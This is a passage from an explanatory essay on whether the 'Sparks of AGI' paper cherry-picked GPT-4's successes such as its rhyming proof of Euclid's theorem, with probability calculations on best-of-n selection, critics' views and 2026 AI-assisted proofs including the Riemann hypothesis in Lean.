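A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has found. In the podcast, Bubeck called the discovery of new knowledge, such as proving theorems that people do not know how to prove, "a very clear frontier" that GPT-4 was not crossing. He said there would be "just no ambiguity" if a system proved such a theorem. He thought this was plausible but was not sure it would happen.

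He then imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but using concepts that no human could understand. "Is the Riemann hypothesis really proven?" he asked. He guessed that it would be, but doubted that such a proof was what people had wanted.

The Riemann hypothesis is also about primes. It implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to the value given by a known formula. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs have a real and an imaginary part. He conjectured that every input that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

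AI systems crossed Bubeck's line several times in 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI, raised the figure to 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one, though he saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with the results written in Lean.

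The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Mowshowitz also accepted the result and noted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a forecasting site had put the date in the 2040s as recently as July, and at around 2035 just before the announcement.

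This closely matches what Bubeck had imagined, including the use of Lean and the difficulty of understanding the result. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof. A version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. He expects much shorter arguments to follow.

Unlike Bubeck's GPT-5, Claude had a human partner. Alpöge says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Memory also contributed, since Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Stepanov for a related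 problem, but neither Alpöge nor Claude could have remembered the proof itself.

The result refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or reword existing proofs, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was doing more than that in 2023. Claude is a different system with more than three years of further development, and Bubeck had said that GPT-4 could not do this kind of work. Even a system that can find new proofs might give Euclid's from memory, as mathematicians who prove their own theorems do. Tests with altered theorems are better evidence about GPT-4, provided they use the 2023 model.

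## Were the examples cherry-picked?

Researchers can make a model look better than it is by choosing which examples to print, even if everything they write is true. They can ask for the same thing several times and print the best answer, or try many tasks and print the ones the model does well.

### Choosing among answers

GPT-4 normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a good proof one minute and a bad one the next. Suppose that one rhyming proof in five is good. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.8, and ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The chance of at least one good proof is

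1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

If a model fails four times out of five, a researcher who makes ten independent attempts still has an 89% chance of getting at least one good answer to publish. The table shows this chance for some other success rates.

| Share of answers that are good | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
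| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A printed success is weaker evidence of GPT-4's ability the more attempts it was chosen from. A reader might start out thinking that GPT-4 gets the proof right either 90% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely. If the researchers made one attempt and it worked, the reader should now give the 90% rate a probability of 82% (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.2). If they printed the best of ten attempts, that probability is only 53%, because even at the 20% rate GPT-4 would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one proof right.

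Readers could correct for any cherry-picking if they knew how many wordings of the prompt the researchers tried, how many answers they generated for each, and how many of those failed. The wordings matter because a small change in a prompt can change the answer a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, list this "prompt sensitivity" among three hard problems in evaluating language models. Neither Mishra, who reprinted both prime proofs, nor Metz's New York Times story gives any of these figures for the proofs.

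Reporting the results of even a few attempts would have helped. Ten good answers out of ten would have been fairly strong evidence of a success rate of at least 74%, since a model with a lower rate would produce ten in a row less than 5% of the time. Mishra did publish all three of ChatGPT's attempts, and anyone who had seen only the third would have thought much better of the model.

Some indirect signs suggest that the Microsoft team was not very selective. Both requests for the theorem produced a recognisable proof. The printed poem has only near rhymes at its central step, and someone choosing from many attempts would probably have found a better one. However, Ece Kamar, one of the researchers, told the New York Times that GPT-4's behaviours "are not always consistent", so it matters how many attempts the team made.

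### Choosing among tasks

Anyone with access to the model could find out whether an answer was lucky by running the prompt again, but this would not reveal whether the task was cherry-picked. Suppose a team tries 100 tasks, and the model always succeeds at 30 and always fails at the other 70. If the team publishes only the 30, every reader who repeats them will get a perfect score, even though the model's success rate across all 100 tasks is 30%.

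Companies can be similarly selective with benchmarks. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* explains that developers have dozens to choose from and can stress the ones on which their model beats its rivals. Companies also commonly emphasise tests they made themselves, or a narrow subset of tasks that suits their model.

Of the complaints about cherry-picking, only Mowshowitz's was about the primes in particular. He wrote that the paper's opening tasks almost seemed chosen as the ones where GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, was most impressive. If he was right, the poem was an example of something language models already did well and was poor evidence of anything new in GPT-4. He was probably right about the verse but less so about the proof, since ChatGPT needed correcting twice before it produced one.

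The timing is also weak evidence against task selection. According to Metz, the rhyming proof was one of the first things the team asked for, so they did not find it by searching through months of experiments. But they did choose to put it near the front of the paper.

Bubeck used hand-made tasks because the standard benchmarks were too easy and might be in the training data. In the Microsoft Research podcast, he added that much of what GPT-4 does has no single right answer. A benchmark for writing film reviews, for example, would contain reviews by people, and GPT-4's review might differ from them because it was worse or better.

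This explains why the team didn't use an automatic score, but not why anyone would leave out the count of successes. A mathematician can mark twenty rhyming proofs as valid or invalid in an afternoon. Bill Gates, quoted by Aaronson in *On overexcitable children*, gave a count when he described an OpenAI demonstration in which GPT correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced high-school biology exam. But Bubeck distrusted tests like well-known exams. Microsoft's approach made it less likely that GPT-4 had seen the answers, but readers can't tell how the questions were chosen. Yu and colleagues later avoided both problems by drawing combinations of skills at random and reporting the share of successes.

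### The complaints about the whole paper

Most critics did not discuss the primes. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times, in a story that Khaleej Times reprinted, that the paper was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the researchers admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but also makes "some really over-the-top claims".

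The admission is partly a defence, because informal observation is a normal way to start studying something new and the researchers said openly that they were doing it. But the title suggested something more rigorous. Bubeck and Peter Lee told the New York Times that they had struggled to describe what GPT-4 was doing, and chose the phrase "Sparks of AGI" in the hope that it would excite their colleagues in the field. That explains why they chose the title, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 showed sparks of AGI. Some readers misunderstood the method. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, described it as "a series of rigorous intelligence tests".

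Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, also called the paper a press release, and wrote that its main claim was so open to interpretation that a calculator might qualify as an early version of AGI. His more serious objection was that OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so other scientists could not check whether the model was reasoning about new problems or had been trained on them. According to Fortune (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company withheld these details mainly because it did not want competitors to copy its work.

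Bubeck didn't know what was in the training data either, so he had to guess which tasks were new. He may well have been right about the TikZ unicorn, but he would have been wrong to guess that a rhyming proof of Euclid's theorem was new, since Mishra had published one in 2010. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against the primes example than against the unicorn.

Outsiders could not simply repeat the experiments, because Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. This made the claims hard to refute, because Microsoft could blame a bad proof from the public model on the later training, while a good one would have supported the paper. The model may also have been changing while the researchers tested it. In *Report on the large language model meeting at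 Berkeley*, Carpenter (2023) recalls a talk in which Yin Tat Lee, another of the researchers, said the team had treated the model as "an evolving black box". Carpenter enjoyed the paper as a list of things GPT-4 could do with fairly simple prompts, but concluded from this and similar talks that the field needed much better ways to evaluate models.

In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) made the general case against "unscientific AGI performance claims". Their main target was a different paper, which reported what looked like a map of the world inside a language model. To show how easily such findings can mislead, they took a model that other researchers had trained on statements from the US central bank and fitted a formula that predicted inflation from the model's internal activity. The formula worked about as well as a simple forecast from past values, which might suggest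 that the model had some understanding of the economy.

Then they gave the model sentences about birds. The formula predicted higher inflation when a sentence described growing numbers of birds and lower inflation when it described falling numbers. The effect was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. The result had looked impressive, and without this test the researchers would have had no sign that anything was wrong with it.

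The experiment was about a model's internal activity, so it has no direct bearing on a poem, but the rule they draw from it does. Researchers tend to ask how likely a result is if the model is intelligent, and forget to ask how likely it is if the model isn't. The calculation with the best of ten attempts is an example. They want claims about AGI to face tests that go "beyond the display of surprise", and Bubeck's "What is going on?" could fairly be called such a display. One such test would have been to ask GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are only finitely many primes. If it had produced eight equally confident-sounding couplets, the original poem would have looked much less like mathematics.

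Bubeck wanted to study much smaller models under controlled conditions, as physicists do. In the podcast, he compared GPT-4 to a waterfall and said that nobody would learn why water freezes by staring at one.

### What one success can show

A single success can prove that a model is able to do something if luck is a poor explanation for it. Suppose a program with no relevant ability had a one-in-a-million chance of writing sixteen lines with Euclid's argument in the right order. Even in a thousand attempts, its chance of producing such a poem would be only about one in a thousand. Selection alone is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's poem, even if the researchers discarded many drafts. GPT-4 could put a known proof into verse at least some of the time.

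GPT-4 might still have been unreliable, which matters most to people who can't check its answers. If a model makes ten attempts and a mathematician picks out the valid proof, the mathematician has done part of the work. A student who is still learning the theorem can't make that selection and has to rely on the first answer.

The researchers also published failures, including a section on GPT-4's inability to plan. In one example, they asked for a poem whose last sentence had the same words as its first in reverse order, and GPT-4 failed. Mowshowitz suspected that the model had misunderstood the instruction, but a team that only wanted to impress would have left the example out either way. In the podcast, Bubeck also volunteered that GPT-4 had sent them to the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

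"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reports success rates where these were easy to get. In a passage that Mowshowitz quoted, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the value of expressions like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 and told it to write out every step. It was right 100% of the time with numbers up to 40 and 90% of the time with numbers up to 200. The published failures make the paper more honest, but they are also chosen examples, so nobody can work out from them how often a rhyming proof goes wrong.

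Selection is a bigger problem for the claim about general intelligence. Each well-chosen example shows that GPT-4 has one more ability, but "general" means that it would also do well on tasks its admirers did not choose. The public release of GPT-4 helped because people could try tasks that Microsoft had not chosen. Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, predicted in March 2023 that people would be won over one at a time, each by a task "that they personally designed and care about". But people are more likely to post striking answers than dull ones, so the examples that spread online were also selected.

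### The paper in 2026

The paper is still a standard reference for the claim that language models have a form of general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites it as explicitly making this "central claim" and credits it with showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in several fields. The responses he discusses concern what such performance means, not how Microsoft picked its examples. One is an argument François Chollet made in 2019, well before GPT-4. He argued that good scores show skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, rather than intelligence.

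Unlike Bubeck, Krakauer treats general intelligence as a correlation. In psychology, the term refers to the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. Krakauer treated 39 models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of these models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58. By this definition, even a fairly chosen list of GPT-4's successes could not have shown general intelligence, because measuring the correlation requires scores from many models.

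When every model takes the same tests, no one can pick a flattering poem. But this brings back the problem Bubeck was trying to avoid because, as Krakauer says, developers train their models on overlapping text and optimise them for known benchmarks. Some selection is also still possible, since many of the scores come from the developers' own reports and more than half of the possible scores were missing.

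Later results have made the charge of cherry-picking less important, but they haven't answered it. Computers have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, so it is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. But it doesn't show how many poems GPT-4 wrote before the one Microsoft published. Asking a current model for the same poem wouldn't show this either, because Microsoft's version has been on the web since 2023 and is probably in the training data.
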